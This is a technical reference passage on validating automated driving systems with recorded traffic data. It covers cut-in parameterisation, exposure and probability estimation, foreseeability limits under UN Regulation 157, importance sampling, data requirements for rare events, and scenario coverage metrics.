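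For cut-ins, treating the lane change as instant distorted the results most. This simplification keeps only the speeds of the two vehicles and places the other car directly in the ego vehicle's lane. The driver model then has less time to react than in reality, so it fails in many runs that it handles safely with the recorded movements. In most cases this made the model look less safe than it was. The exception was the Reg157 model when failure meant a low TTC or hard braking, because the other car's acceleration then mattered more than the shape of its lane change.

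The regulation's description of a cut-in includes the car's sideways speed but assumes the car keeps a constant speed along the road. Adding one parameter, the car's average acceleration, improved the F1 scores. The best results generally came from singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds a few typical curves and describes each recorded movement as a weighted sum of them. Four or five numbers were enough for cut-ins.

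Simplification can also hide failures. When the vehicle ahead braked, the regulation's description missed many failures because it replaces the actual braking with its average. A driver who brakes at 1 m/s² for two seconds and then at 6 m/s² for one second averages 2.7 m/s², so the simplified version leaves out the hard braking that caused the failure. For cut-outs, the version with an instant lane change and constant speeds missed so many failures of the RSS and fuzzy safety models that its F1 score was close to zero. No single parameterisation was best for every scenario, driver model and definition of failure. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require manufacturers to justify the one they choose.

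Simulating a lane change as instant can make a test too strict or too lenient, depending on whether the simulation is used to test the ADS or to set the standard it must meet. If an ADS fails only because the lane change is instant, its developer may make it more cautious than necessary. But Regulation 157 also uses a simulated skilled driver to decide which collisions an ADS must be able to avoid. If this driver crashes only because the lane change is instant, the collision counts as unavoidable, and an ADS that crashes in the same scenario can be excused.

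All the events in the study come from daytime motorway driving in good weather, and the ten starting headways were invented. A real driver might not cut in at a headway of 0.2 seconds, or might do it differently. The results show how much simplification can change a test, but not how often an ADS would fail on the road.

### A crash that nobody recorded

Once the cut-in is a set of parameters, engineers can choose values that nobody drove. The recorded event is the point (30 m/s, 25 m/s, 20 m, 4 s), and the required deceleration is 0.63 m/s². Suppose they move to 35 m/s for the ego vehicle, 20 m/s for the other car and a gap of 10 metres, and keep the duration at four seconds. All these values lie within the illustrative ranges given for the cut-in at the start of this reference. The required deceleration is now

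(35 − 20)² / (2 × 10) = 11.25 m/s².

Tyres on a dry road usually allow braking at about 8 to 10 m/s², and the careful and competent driver brakes at no more than 7.59 m/s². A vehicle that brakes this hard from the moment the other car crosses the marking would still hit it at about 8.6 m/s. If the driver takes 0.6 seconds to react, the gap shrinks from ten metres to one before braking starts, and the cars collide at almost the full 15 m/s. The logical scenario therefore contains a crash, although in the recorded event the driver could have avoided a collision by easing off the accelerator.

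Whether the ADS could prevent this crash depends on the fourth parameter, the duration of the lane change. The other car begins to move sideways two seconds before it reaches the marking, when the gap is 10 + 15 × 2 = 40 metres. An ADS that recognises the lane change at this point needs only moderate braking of 225 / 80 = 2.8 m/s². If the lane change takes two seconds instead of four, the gap at the start is 25 metres and the required deceleration is 4.5 m/s². If the lane change is instant, the ADS has no warning and needs the full 11.25 m/s². Leaving out the duration to save a parameter therefore turns a crash that a good system would prevent into one that no system could prevent by braking.

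Engineers cannot tell from a single recorded event whether anyone would pull out at 72 km/h just 10 metres ahead of a car doing 126 km/h. They need many recorded cut-ins, and they have to look at the speeds and the gap together, since drivers may accept a short gap mainly when the car behind is not much faster.

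## Estimating parameter ranges and probabilities

To estimate how often someone pulls out at 72 km/h ten metres ahead of a car doing 126 km/h, engineers need data from many recorded cut-ins. They use the data to estimate exposure, which is the number of cut-ins per hour or kilometre of driving, and a probability distribution over the speeds, the gap and the duration. The distribution gives the share of cut-ins that resemble this one. Multiplying that share by the exposure gives the rate at which these dangerous cut-ins occur.

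### How often a scenario occurs

If *T* hours of recordings contain *n* events, the estimated exposure is *n* / *T*. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, used 63 hours of data from one instrumented car, which 20 experienced drivers drove repeatedly around the same 50-kilometre route. They found 297 cut-ins, or 4.71 per hour. If cut-ins happen independently and at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the count is about √*n*, and a 95% interval for the exposure is

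(*n* ± 1.96√*n*) / *T*,

which gives 4.2 to 5.3 cut-ins per hour. The true uncertainty is larger, because cut-ins cluster in dense traffic. In their StreetWise report, de Gelder and colleagues therefore base the uncertainty on how much the count varies from hour to hour.

The interval also leaves out differences in how researchers count. De Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric*, found 289 cut-ins and 1,150 cases of a braking vehicle ahead in the same 63 hours. The 2023 study has 1,300 such braking cases, which is 13% more, although the sampling error on 1,300 events is only about 5%.

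Location matters more. In the highD drone recordings, de Gelder and Op den Camp found 2,992 cut-ins. The recordings cover about 110,000 vehicles, each in view for around 13.6 seconds, or some 415 hours of driving in total, which gives an exposure of roughly seven cut-ins per hour. The instrumented car's figure is a third lower, probably because its route included city and country roads. An exposure estimate applies only to an ODD with similar roads and traffic.

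Production cars could supply data from far more places. Reichenbächer and colleagues plan to have each car divide the movements of surrounding vehicles into simple actions, such as a lane change or braking. It would then fit a curve to each action, for example a fifth-degree polynomial, and transmit only the coefficients. Their 2024 paper is a research plan that leaves open which curves to use and how to represent correlations between the parameters, so it does not yet provide exposure figures that a test engineer could use.

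### Combining crash records with naturalistic driving

Crashes are too rare to estimate their rates from most recordings, but police records cover a whole country. Ali and colleagues, at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, combined ten years of US crash records with SHRP 2 to study turns at intersections. To get a rate from the police records, they estimated that cars of the same kinds and ages had driven about 26 trillion miles. The table gives their results, with all rates converted to the same unit.

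| Source | Share that involve a turn at an intersection | Rate of such cases per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in fatal crashes | 13.3% | 0.15 |
| Vehicles in non-fatal crashes reported to police | 27.3% | 89 |
| SHRP 2 crashes | 19.4% | 914 |
| SHRP 2 near-crashes | 12.7% | 2,430 |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because the police figures count vehicles and the SHRP 2 figures count events. But the shares show that a scenario's importance depends on the severity considered. Ranking scenarios by near-crashes alone would give turns at intersections less than half the weight they have among police-reported crashes. Motorcycles and heavy vehicles also make up a much larger share of the fatal crashes in this scenario than of the other events.

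Ali and colleagues also searched the continuous SHRP 2 data for ordinary turns and analysed more than 2.1 million, or about 0.4 per trip. Most trips must include several turns, so the search either covered only some of the driving or missed most turns, and the count is too low to estimate exposure. The sample is still large enough for a distribution, and Ali and colleagues computed how far the car turned, its speed and its peak sideways acceleration.

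They suggest using these distributions to fill in the speeds and accelerations that police records lack. This assumes that drivers who crashed were turning at the same speeds as ordinary drivers. If fast turns lead to more crashes, as seems likely, the resulting test scenarios will have lower speeds than the crashes they represent. Speeds from the crashes and near-crashes in SHRP 2 would be more suitable, but only about 1,200 of these involve a turn at an intersection.

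### From a list of events to a distribution

A histogram is the simplest estimate of a distribution. It divides the range of a parameter into intervals of width *w*, and the probability density in an interval with *n*ⱼ of the *N* events is *n*ⱼ / (*N* × *w*). If 30 of 300 gaps lie between 10 and 15 metres, the density there is 30 / (300 × 5) = 0.02 per metre.

Histograms need many events once there is more than one parameter. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) describes a cut-in by the gap, up to 90 metres, and the speed difference, from −20 to +10 m/s. Dividing these ranges into cells of 1 metre by 1 m/s gives 2,700 cells. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) had 414,770 cut-ins from a large field trial at the University of Michigan, an average of about 150 per cell. The 297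 cut-ins from the instrumented car would leave at least 89% of the cells empty. An empty cell has an estimated probability of zero, which is clearly wrong for a combination that lies between two recorded ones.

A kernel density estimate (KDE) avoids the empty cells by placing a small bell curve on every recorded event and averaging the curves. For *d* parameters it is

*f*(*x*) = 1 / (*N* *h*^*d*) × Σᵢ *K*((*x* − *x*ᵢ) / *h*),

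where *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th recorded event, *K* is the standard bell curve in *d* dimensions, and the bandwidth *h* is the width of the curves. Suppose there are three recorded gaps of 10, 20 and 40 metres, and *h* is 5 metres. At 15 metres, the curves around 10 and 20 each contribute 0.242 and the third almost nothing, so the density is 0.484 / (3 × 5) = 0.032 per metre. With *h* = 2 metres it would be only 0.006. Researchers usually choose *h* by leaving out each event in turn and finding the value that best predicts the omitted events.

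Bell curves also assign some probability to impossible values, such as negative gaps. De Gelder and Op den Camp therefore estimated the density of the gap's logarithm, which can take any value, and converted the result back to a density for the gap itself.

A Gaussian mixture uses a few larger bell curves instead of one per event:

*f*(*x*) = Σₖ πₖ × *N*(*x*; μₖ, Σₖ).

Here *N* is the bell curve with centre μₖ, Σₖ describes its widths and tilt, and the weights πₖ add up to 1. One curve might describe cut-ins in dense traffic, with short gaps and similar speeds, and another cut-ins on an open motorway. A mixture is easy to sample from, and three curves over two parameters need only 17 numbers. However, the estimated probability of an extreme cut-in depends on how fast the nearest curve falls off, and that curve was fitted mostly to ordinary events.

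Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario*, tested a related model, a piecewise mixture, on more than 400,000 lane changes from the Michigan trial. A piecewise mixture can follow the data more closely in different parts of the range. In their simulations, it gave more accurate results than a single distribution, with less computation.

### Gap and speed difference belong together

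Engineers can simplify the task by estimating a separate distribution for each parameter and multiplying the distributions together. This is correct only if the parameters are independent, and in cut-ins they probably are not. The invented figures below describe 1,000 cut-ins in which drivers accept a short gap only when the car behind is not much faster.

| | Closing speed up to 10 m/s | Closing speed above 10 m/s | Total |
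|---|---|---|---|
| Gap below 20 m | 199 | 1 | 200 |
| Gap of 20 m or more | 751 | 49 | 800 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The gap is below 20 metres in 20% of the cut-ins, and the closing speed is above 10 m/s in 5%. If the two were independent, both would occur in 1% of cut-ins, or 10 per 1,000, but the data contain only one per 1,000. At 4.71 cut-ins per hour, a model that assumes independence predicts one of these dangerous cut-ins every 21 hours, while the data contain one every 210. The model would therefore make an ADS that failed only in these cases appear ten times as dangerous as it is.

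The error can also make the ADS look safer than it is. Drivers who move into a short gap may change lanes faster than others. If so, multiplying separate distributions for gap and duration underestimates how often both are short. A KDE fitted to complete events avoids errors in both directions, because each bell curve is centred on an observed combination of values.

The same applies to conditions outside the traffic. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 requires developers to account for the dependence between a scenario and its triggering conditions. If road spray both hides cars from the sensors and leads drivers to keep longer gaps, multiplying the probability of spray by that of a short gap gives the wrong rate for the two occurring together.

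### Generating new cut-ins and checking them

De Gelder, Hof and colleagues wanted to generate realistic variations of recorded events without deciding beforehand which parameters matter. They described each cut-in with 103 numbers: the other car's speed and sideways position at 50 moments, the duration, the ego vehicle's starting speed and the starting distance. That was far too many to estimate a distribution from 289 events, so they used singular value decomposition to reduce them to the weights of three typical curves. For events where the vehicle ahead braked, the same method reduced 53 numbers to four and preserved 90% of the variation.

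They then fitted a KDE to the reduced numbers and sampled 10,000 events of each type from it. For each sample, the software picks a recorded event at random, adds random noise with standard deviation *h* to each of its numbers, and converts the result back into a movement.

To check the results, they needed a measure of how well the generated events represent real traffic. They used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change needed to turn one set of events into another. If the recorded gaps are 10, 20 and 30 metres and the generated ones are 12, 20 and 34, the distance is (2 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 2 metres. A generator that only copied recorded events would be very close to the events it copied, so they kept 20% of the recordings out of the generator as a test set. Their measure is

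*M* = *D*_test + 0.25 × (*D*_test − *D*_train),

where *D*_test is the distance from the generated events to the test set and *D*_train the distance to the events that the generator used. The second term penalises copying, and a lower *M* is better.

For the braking scenario, the new method gave a better *M* (0.843) than reusing the recorded events unchanged (0.967). It also did better than fixed parameters, a single bell curve or independent distributions. For cut-ins the scores were closer, and assuming independence was slightly better than modelling the dependence (1.28 against 1.30). This is consistent with the example of gap and speed difference, because singular value decomposition produces uncorrelated numbers by construction, which leaves little dependence to model, and 231 training events are too few to reveal it.

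Because the true distribution of traffic is unknown, the measure *M* was tested on artificial data drawn from a known distribution. For cut-ins, *M* had a correlation of 0.987 with the true distance, compared with 0.824 for *D*_test alone. So *M* works well for choosing between methods and numbers of parameters.

The Wasserstein distance is much less informative about danger because it is an average, so leaving out the ten most dangerous of 10,000 cut-ins would hardly change it. De Gelder and colleagues also warn that the method is unlikely to generate emergency braking or a reckless cut-in if the recordings contain none.

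### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

Tests can't cover an unlimited range of values, so someone has to set limits. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable," but it does not define "reasonably foreseeable" numerically.

Nakamura and colleagues, in work for the Japanese research project SAKURA, proposed deriving the limits from recorded traffic. As de Gelder and Op den Camp describe it, they fit a standard distribution to each parameter and keep the range that contains, for example, 99% of the probability, assuming that the parameters are independent. How rare the excluded cases are depends on how often the scenario occurs. For cut-ins at 4.71 per hour, the excluded 1% occurs about once in 21 hours. For a scenario that happens once in 1,000 hours, it occurs once in 100,000 hours.

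De Gelder and Op den Camp instead set a limit ε on how often a scenario with values outside the range may occur:

exposure × (1 − *P*) = ε,

where *P* is the probability that the values lie inside the range. With ε = 0.1 per hour, *P* must be 1 − 0.1 / 4.71 = 0.979 for cut-ins. They used a KDE, without assuming independence, and the table shows the limits they chose.

| Limit | Shortest gap | Lowest speed of the other car, as a share of the ego vehicle's speed |
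|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 per hour | 3.1 m | 70% |
| ε = 0.01 per hour | 0.9 m | 10% |

The cut-in at 72 km/h ahead of a car travelling at 126 km/h has a speed ratio of 57%, so it is unforeseeable under the first limit and foreseeable under the second. A separate estimate that used only the most extreme tenth of the speed ratios classifies the cut-in the same way, with limits of 81% and 42%. The two methods agree less well for a braking vehicle ahead. At ε = 0.01, average decelerations up to 5.4 m/s² are foreseeable under the KDE, but only those up to 3.4 m/s² are under the other method.

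Many ranges satisfy the equation, and de Gelder and Op den Camp present theirs as one possibility. Each range is a box with separate limits for each parameter, so its corners include combinations of values that are rarer than some it excludes. For example, the first box includes a gap of 3.2 metres with the other car at 71% of the ego vehicle's speed, though each value alone is already near the extreme of what drivers do.

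The larger problem is the size of ε. Someone who drives 300 hours a year would meet about 30 "unforeseeable" cut-ins a year at ε = 0.1 per hour, and three at 0.01. Figures from Ali and colleagues imply that a US light vehicle is involved in a non-fatal police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles, or about 10,000 hours at 30 mph. A limit of 0.01 per hour would therefore allow developers to ignore events a hundred times as frequent as such crashes. The values of ε illustrate the method and are not proposals for regulation, but a much smaller ε would put the limits far outside the range observed in 63 hours of data.

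Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2022), again as described by de Gelder and Op den Camp, created new scenarios from the company's driving data and counted them as foreseeable even if nobody had observed them.

For "preventable", Regulation 157 does give numbers. The system must avoid a slower car that cuts in if the TTC, measured as the car enters the lane, is greater than

Δ*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

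where Δ*v* is the closing speed, provided that the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The first term is the TTC needed to shed the closing speed at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before full braking. In the original recorded cut-in, with a closing speed of 5 m/s and a gap of 20 metres, the limit is 0.77 seconds and the TTC is 4 seconds, so the system must avoid the collision. In the dangerous version, the limit is 1.6 seconds and the TTC only 0.67, so the system may crash. Yet the earlier calculation showed that moderate braking would be enough if the system reacted when the other car began to move sideways.

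De Gelder and Op den Camp treat preventability as a matter of degree, because attentive drivers do not all react equally fast. Their simulated driver reacts in 0.92 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.28, and brakes at no more than 6 m/s². If a car cuts in 8 metres ahead at a closing speed of 5 m/s, braking uses up 2.1 metres of the gap. The driver therefore crashes if the reaction takes longer than about 1.2 seconds, which happens in about one case in six. The regulation's formula requires an ADS to always avoid this collision, because a TTC of 1.6 seconds counts as enough time to do so.

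#### The rules in 2026

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA calls the two regulations the beginning of a framework that will need refinement.

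According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the new rules require manufacturers to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also support it with credible tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, and monitor the vehicles after approval. Recorded data can therefore supply scenarios before approval and help check them afterwards. A manufacturer who excludes a scenario as too rare will need data to defend that choice.

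The EU has had its own approval rules since 2022. De Gelder and colleagues described them in 2024 as covering four designated uses of automated driving. ISO 34502, the 2022 standard on test scenarios for limited-access highways, also limits tests to what is reasonably foreseeable. The standard is voluntary, but a developer can cite it in a safety case.

### Testing what is common or what is dangerous

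Once engineers have a parameter distribution, they have to choose which values to test. They can sample in proportion to frequency, so that most tests cover common cut-ins, or concentrate on dangerous ones.

Frequency-based sampling lets testers estimate the crash rate on the road directly from test results. If an ADS crashes in 2 of 100,000 cut-ins drawn from the true distribution, and cut-ins happen 4.71 times an hour, the expected rate is about one cut-in crash every 10,600 hours. The method also tests ordinary situations, where an ADS may fail for reasons that no criticality measure captures, such as a camera misreading an unusual car. Neurohr and colleagues note that a tiny change in input can change the output of machine-learning software, so an ADS that handles one easy cut-in may fail in a very similar one.

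The drawback is that nearly all the samples are easy. Neurohr and colleagues also question the approach's assumption that the most frequent scenarios are the most relevant to safety. Unlikely combinations can be critical, and engineers can easily miss them by using a coarse grid or leaving out rare values. Dropping every combination with a probability below 1%, for example, would remove the one dangerous cut-in among the 1,000 in the table, although someone who drives 300 hours a year would encounter such a cut-in about once a year.

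Concentrating on critical values finds failures with far fewer tests. It also fits a legal standard that requires an ADS to avoid every foreseeable and preventable collision, however rare. Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues (2021) proposed this kind of sampling for road approval in Singapore in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, with test values drawn mainly from the tails of the distributions. The engineer also has to know which tail to use, because a 120-metre gap is as rare as a short one but isn't dangerous.

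Neurohr and colleagues list other limitations. Weaknesses in the criticality measure and its threshold carry over to the search, which also cannot find a danger that the simulator does not model. The critical combinations may form several separate regions, for example one with very short gaps and another with longer gaps and a fast-approaching ego vehicle. An optimiser that starts near one region may never reach the others, so engineers may have to run it repeatedly from different starting points.

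Results from critical tests are also weak evidence of the crash rate on the road. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 108 cut-in tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, without a collision. In 93 of them, the initial TTC was between 0.32 and 2.17 seconds, so most were demanding. But zero crashes in 108 runs is still compatible with a crash rate of up to 2.7% for this mix of tests. Converting that rate into crashes per hour would require the probability of each test case in real traffic.

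Importance sampling makes this conversion possible. Engineers draw the test values from a distribution *g* that favours dangerous cases, then weight each result by how much rarer the case is in the real distribution *f*:

crash probability ≈ (1 / *n*) × Σⱼ *R*(*x*ⱼ) × *f*(*x*ⱼ) / *g*(*x*ⱼ),

where *n* is the number of runs and *R* is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose an ADS always crashes in a group of cut-ins that make up 1 in 100,000 of the real ones. Frequency-based sampling would need 100,000 runs to produce one crash on average. If *g* draws one run in ten from this group, 1,000 runs produce about 100 crashes, each with a weight of 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001. The estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is correct.

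Engineers therefore do not have to choose between the two aims, provided that *g* leaves some chance of drawing every case in which the ADS might fail. They still need a way to find the dangerous cases. De Gelder and Op den Camp ran a first round of simulations with values drawn from *f* and built *g* around those with the lowest TTC. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019) searches for critical cut-ins with a simulated stand-in for the ADS and combines the difficulty of each with its exposure frequency. It describes a cut-in only by gap and speed difference and assumes that the other car then keeps its speed. This leaves out cars that pull in and brake, as well as the duration of the lane change, which affected the outcome of the dangerous cut-in.

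Importance sampling reduces the number of simulation runs needed, but not the amount of driving data. The weights contain *f*, so an error in the estimated probability of the dangerous cases carries over in full to the crash rate. De Gelder and colleagues measure part of this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing samples from the recorded events, with repeats, and estimating *f* again each time. Only the weights change, so the simulations do not have to be repeated. In their test of an adaptive cruise control system, the uncertainty shrank as the data grew from 20 to 60 hours. However, bootstrapping can only reuse recorded events. If none of the 297 cut-ins came close to the one at 72 km/h, the estimated probability of that cut-in depends mainly on the bandwidth *h*.

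## How much data rare events require

Bootstrapping cannot supply cut-ins that nobody recorded, so engineers who want to know about the rarest ones have to record more traffic. How much more depends mainly on how rare the scenario is.

### Counting kilometres

Suppose a scenario occurs on average once in 10 million kilometres. If *r* is its rate per kilometre and *d* the distance recorded, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of recording it exactly *k* times:

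P(*k*) = (*rd*)^*k* × e^(−*rd*) / *k*!

The probability of recording no examples (*k* = 0) is e^(−*rd*). Over one million kilometres, *rd* = 0.1 and e^(−0.1) = 0.905, so the recording has about a 90% chance of missing the scenario. A 95% chance of recording it at least once requires e^(−*rd*) = 0.05, so the distance must be −ln(0.05) / *r*, or about 3 / *r*, which is 30 million kilometres. An expected 100 examples for fitting the parameters requires *rd* = 100, or one billion kilometres.

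| Recording | Distance | Expected examples | Chance of recording none |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD | 45,000 km | 0.0045 | 99.6% |
| One million kilometres | 1 million km | 0.1 | 90% |
| euroFOT | 35 million km | 3.5 | 3% |
| SHRP 2 | 55 million km | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| One billion kilometres | 1,000 million km | 100 | practically zero |

Driving one billion kilometres, 18 times the distance driven in SHRP 2, gives only an even chance of recording 100 or more examples. A 95% chance requires about 1.17 billion kilometres. Even 100 examples are few for a scenario with several parameters that depend on one another.

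According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), the formula assumes that two events practically never happen at once, that the expected number of events grows in proportion to the distance, and that each event is independent of the others. Real traffic violates the last two assumptions. A scenario that needs an icy road has a rate of zero in July, so a million summer kilometres add no examples of it. If a ladder falls onto a motorway and twenty cars swerve around it within ten minutes, a fleet that records all twenty has twenty examples of the same hazard. In both cases the recording contains less information than its length suggests, so the distances in the table are best read as minimums.

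The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of a scenario that a search fails to find. If a search of *d* kilometres finds no instance, the rate is below 3 / *d* with 95% confidence. Finding no reversing car in highD's 45,000 kilometres therefore shows only that, at this confidence, such cars appear less than once in 15,000 kilometres on those roads. ISO 21448 uses this reasoning to set the test distance for an automatic emergency braking system. The system must not brake without cause more often than a chosen rate *A*, and it passes if it drives −ln(α) / *A* kilometres without doing so, where α is the accepted risk of passing a system that exceeds this rate. Raising the confidence (1 − α) from 67%, the figure in the standard's example, to 99% makes the distance about four times as long. If the system brakes without cause even once, it fails, and engineers cannot simply extend the drive,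 because that would give a bad system a second chance to pass by luck.

Splitting a rare event into two steps and measuring the rate of each can reduce the test driving needed. In an example from Betschinske and colleagues, braking software first wrongly predicts a collision and only sometimes brakes as a result. If wrong predictions occur once in 10,000 kilometres and one in 1,000 of them leads to braking, wrong braking happens once in 10 million kilometres. A few hundred thousand kilometres are enough to measure the first rate roughly. Measuring the second takes several thousand wrong predictions, which still means tens of millions of kilometres unless engineers can reuse recordings from older vehicles. They then have to show that the older sensors led to the same kinds of wrong prediction.

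### The urn test

Engineers do not know which rare scenarios their recordings lack, but they can estimate how common a missing type could be. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this that Hauer and colleagues proposed in 2019. The test treats each scenario type as a kind of coupon, drawn with a probability equal to its share of the recorded scenarios. The engineer adds one imaginary type with a small probability *p*, scales the other probabilities down so that they all add up to 1, and has a computer draw coupons until every type has appeared. After many repetitions, the engineer finds the number of draws that was enough in 95% of them. A collection with that many scenarios probably contains every type that is more common than *p*.

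When the imaginary type had a probability of *p* = 0.001, Hauer and colleagues needed 2,991 scenarios with 15 known types and 3,001 with 45. The Poisson formula gives 3 / 0.001, or about 3,000. The number of known types hardly matters as long as they are common, because the imaginary type is nearly always the last to appear.

The urn test therefore does not reduce the mileage required. Researchers have extracted about 237,000 scenarios of ten simple kinds from highD, roughly five per kilometre. At that density, a type that makes up one in 100,000 scenarios occurs once in 20,000 kilometres, which many people drive in a year or two. A type that occurs once in 10 million kilometres makes up one in 50 million scenarios. For that type, the test requires 150 million scenarios, which again takes 30 million kilometres.

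Roßberg and colleagues applied the test to categories that a neural network had formed. They cut highD into three-second scenarios with up to nine vehicles and trained an autoencoder that assigns each scenario to the most similar entry in a catalogue of fixed size. They built three catalogues and computed how many scenarios each would need.

| Categories in use | Scenarios needed, *p* = 0.001 | Scenarios needed, *p* = 0.0001 |
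|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 |

For *p* = 0.001, the training set of 9,841 scenarios is more than large enough with 64 categories but only a third of the required size with 128. The likely reason is that the finer catalogues contain categories with a single example, and finding another example of a category that makes up one in 9,841 scenarios takes about 30,000 draws. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that using fewer categories requires less data but risks grouping different scenarios together, and they know of no reliable way to choose the number.

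The result has two further weaknesses. Roßberg and colleagues balanced the dataset to make lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and lane keeping about equally common, so its proportions differ from those on the road. The network also assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, so a car reversing on the motorway would end up in a category of slow vehicles. The urn test assumes that somebody notices a new type when it appears, which this catalogue makes unlikely.

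### Saturation

Another approach is to track how quickly new types appear. Hartjen and colleagues (2020) counted the distinct sequences of manoeuvres in recorded data. As the recording grows, the count rises quickly at first and then levels off, which suggests that more driving will add few new sequences. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, object that nobody knows the total number of possible sequences, so the count cannot be converted into a percentage of them.

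The curve can also flatten before the recording contains every type. Suppose 50 types each occur once in 1,000 kilometres on average, and another 50 each occur once in 10 million. After 10,000 kilometres, the recording almost certainly contains all the common types, and the curve stands at about 50. Over the next 90,000 kilometres it rises by about half a type on average. An engineer looking at this curve would conclude that the collection was complete, although about half of the types were missing. The rare types raise the curve noticeably only at distances that few projects reach.

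### Coverage of a chosen list

If engineers fix a list of things to look for, they can compute a percentage. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp did this for the 237,000 highD scenarios. Their list had ten scenario categories, such as a cut-in or a braking vehicle ahead, and 18 tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle alongside in the left lane". If *N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of scenarios of category *C* with tag *L*, their tag-based coverage is

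coverage(*n*) = 1 / (*n* × number of tags × number of categories) × Σ min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)),

where the sum runs over all 180 pairs and *n* is the number of examples wanted for each. For *n* = 10 the coverage was 100%. The rarest pair had 12 examples. It consisted of the ego vehicle changing lane in front of another vehicle while a vehicle nearby moved to the right. For *n* = 100, the counts give about 97%.

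Their other three measures test whether the categories account for everything in the recording. One is the share of moments that belong to a scenario in at least one of the ten categories, which was about 75%. Adding a category for "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would have raised it to 100%. Another is the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario. It reached 100% for vehicles ahead in the same lane within 10 metres and fell when the area was larger, partly because no category covered vehicles two lanes away. The third also checks whether each vehicle is part of a scenario for the whole time it is nearby.

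These measures are useful for finding gaps that engineers can name, but 100% coverage shows only that the recording contains everything on the list. The highD team flew in dry, sunny weather, and the list has no tag for rain. If engineers added one, coverage for *n* = 10 would fall only to 95%, because 18 of the 19 tags would still have enough examples. Coverage also does not measure danger, since ten cut-ins with a truck nearby can all be gentle. Broad categories make full coverage easy, and de Gelder and colleagues note that "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would together account for every moment. False detections raise the figure too, because the software counts them like real cut-ins.

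They leave open how high the coverage should be. Betschinske and colleagues searched the literature for a threshold and found none.

#### Lists built from combinations

In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) used a computer to generate the list of scenario classes. They defined features of city driving in a formal logic. For example, a vehicle counts as driving through a junction if its road is a junction in at least 80% of the recorded moments. They arranged the features in a tree, which rules out some impossible combinations, such as changing lanes on a single-lane road. Each remaining combination is a scenario class, so a few dozen features produce thousands of classes.

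The method was tested on 113,767 segments of traffic simulated in CARLA, where a segment is, for example, one pass through a junction. These segments covered 26% of the classes in the full tree, and the other 3,702 classes never appeared. On the same data, a smaller tree with only the features of the road and the ego vehicle's driving on it reached 100% coverage after 12,233 segments. Another smaller tree, which also included other road users, reached 48%, and three quarters of the segments fell into 15 of its classes.

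Some of the missing classes may be impossible, since the tree gives only an upper limit on the number of combinations. Others are missing because CARLA's standard autopilot rarely does certain things. It overtook in 0.25% of the segments on multi-lane roads and never while facing a red light. The 3,702 missing classes are too many to check one by one, so Schallau and colleagues looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. They found five, few enough for an engineer to check.

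Reported driving hours can also overstate the amount of independent data. Schallau and colleagues report 1,104 hours of driving, but they simulated 100 runs of five minutes and treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle. All the vehicles in a run shared one town and one kind of weather, so the data contain only 100 independent samples of the weather. Drone recordings call for the same caution because every vehicle in them is also treated as the ego vehicle once.

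A list can also come from a different, larger dataset. In *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Stanford and the robot-vehicle company Nuro checked their driving data against 95 types of conflict from SHRP 2, including leaving the road and turning across another vehicle's path. People labelled some of the clips, a vision-language model learned from them to label more, and a small network learned to predict those labels from data that the vehicle's software had already computed. If a conflict type has no examples, the fleet's data has a gap that could not have been found from that data alone. The list is still limited to conflicts that SHRP 2's drivers experienced.

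### Extrapolating to crashes

Extreme value theory estimates how often an event happens, even if the data contain no examples of it. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements. For traffic, researchers take a criticality measure such as time to collision (TTC), fit a curve to its most dangerous values and extend the curve to a TTC of zero, which is a collision.

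*NsBM-GAT* (2025) describes two ways of selecting the dangerous values. The block method divides the data into equal parts and keeps the worst value from each. If *x* is the TTC with a minus sign, so that larger values are worse, the distribution of the worst values approaches the generalised extreme value distribution:

*F*(*x*) = exp(−[1 + ξ(*x* − μ) / σ]^(−1/ξ))

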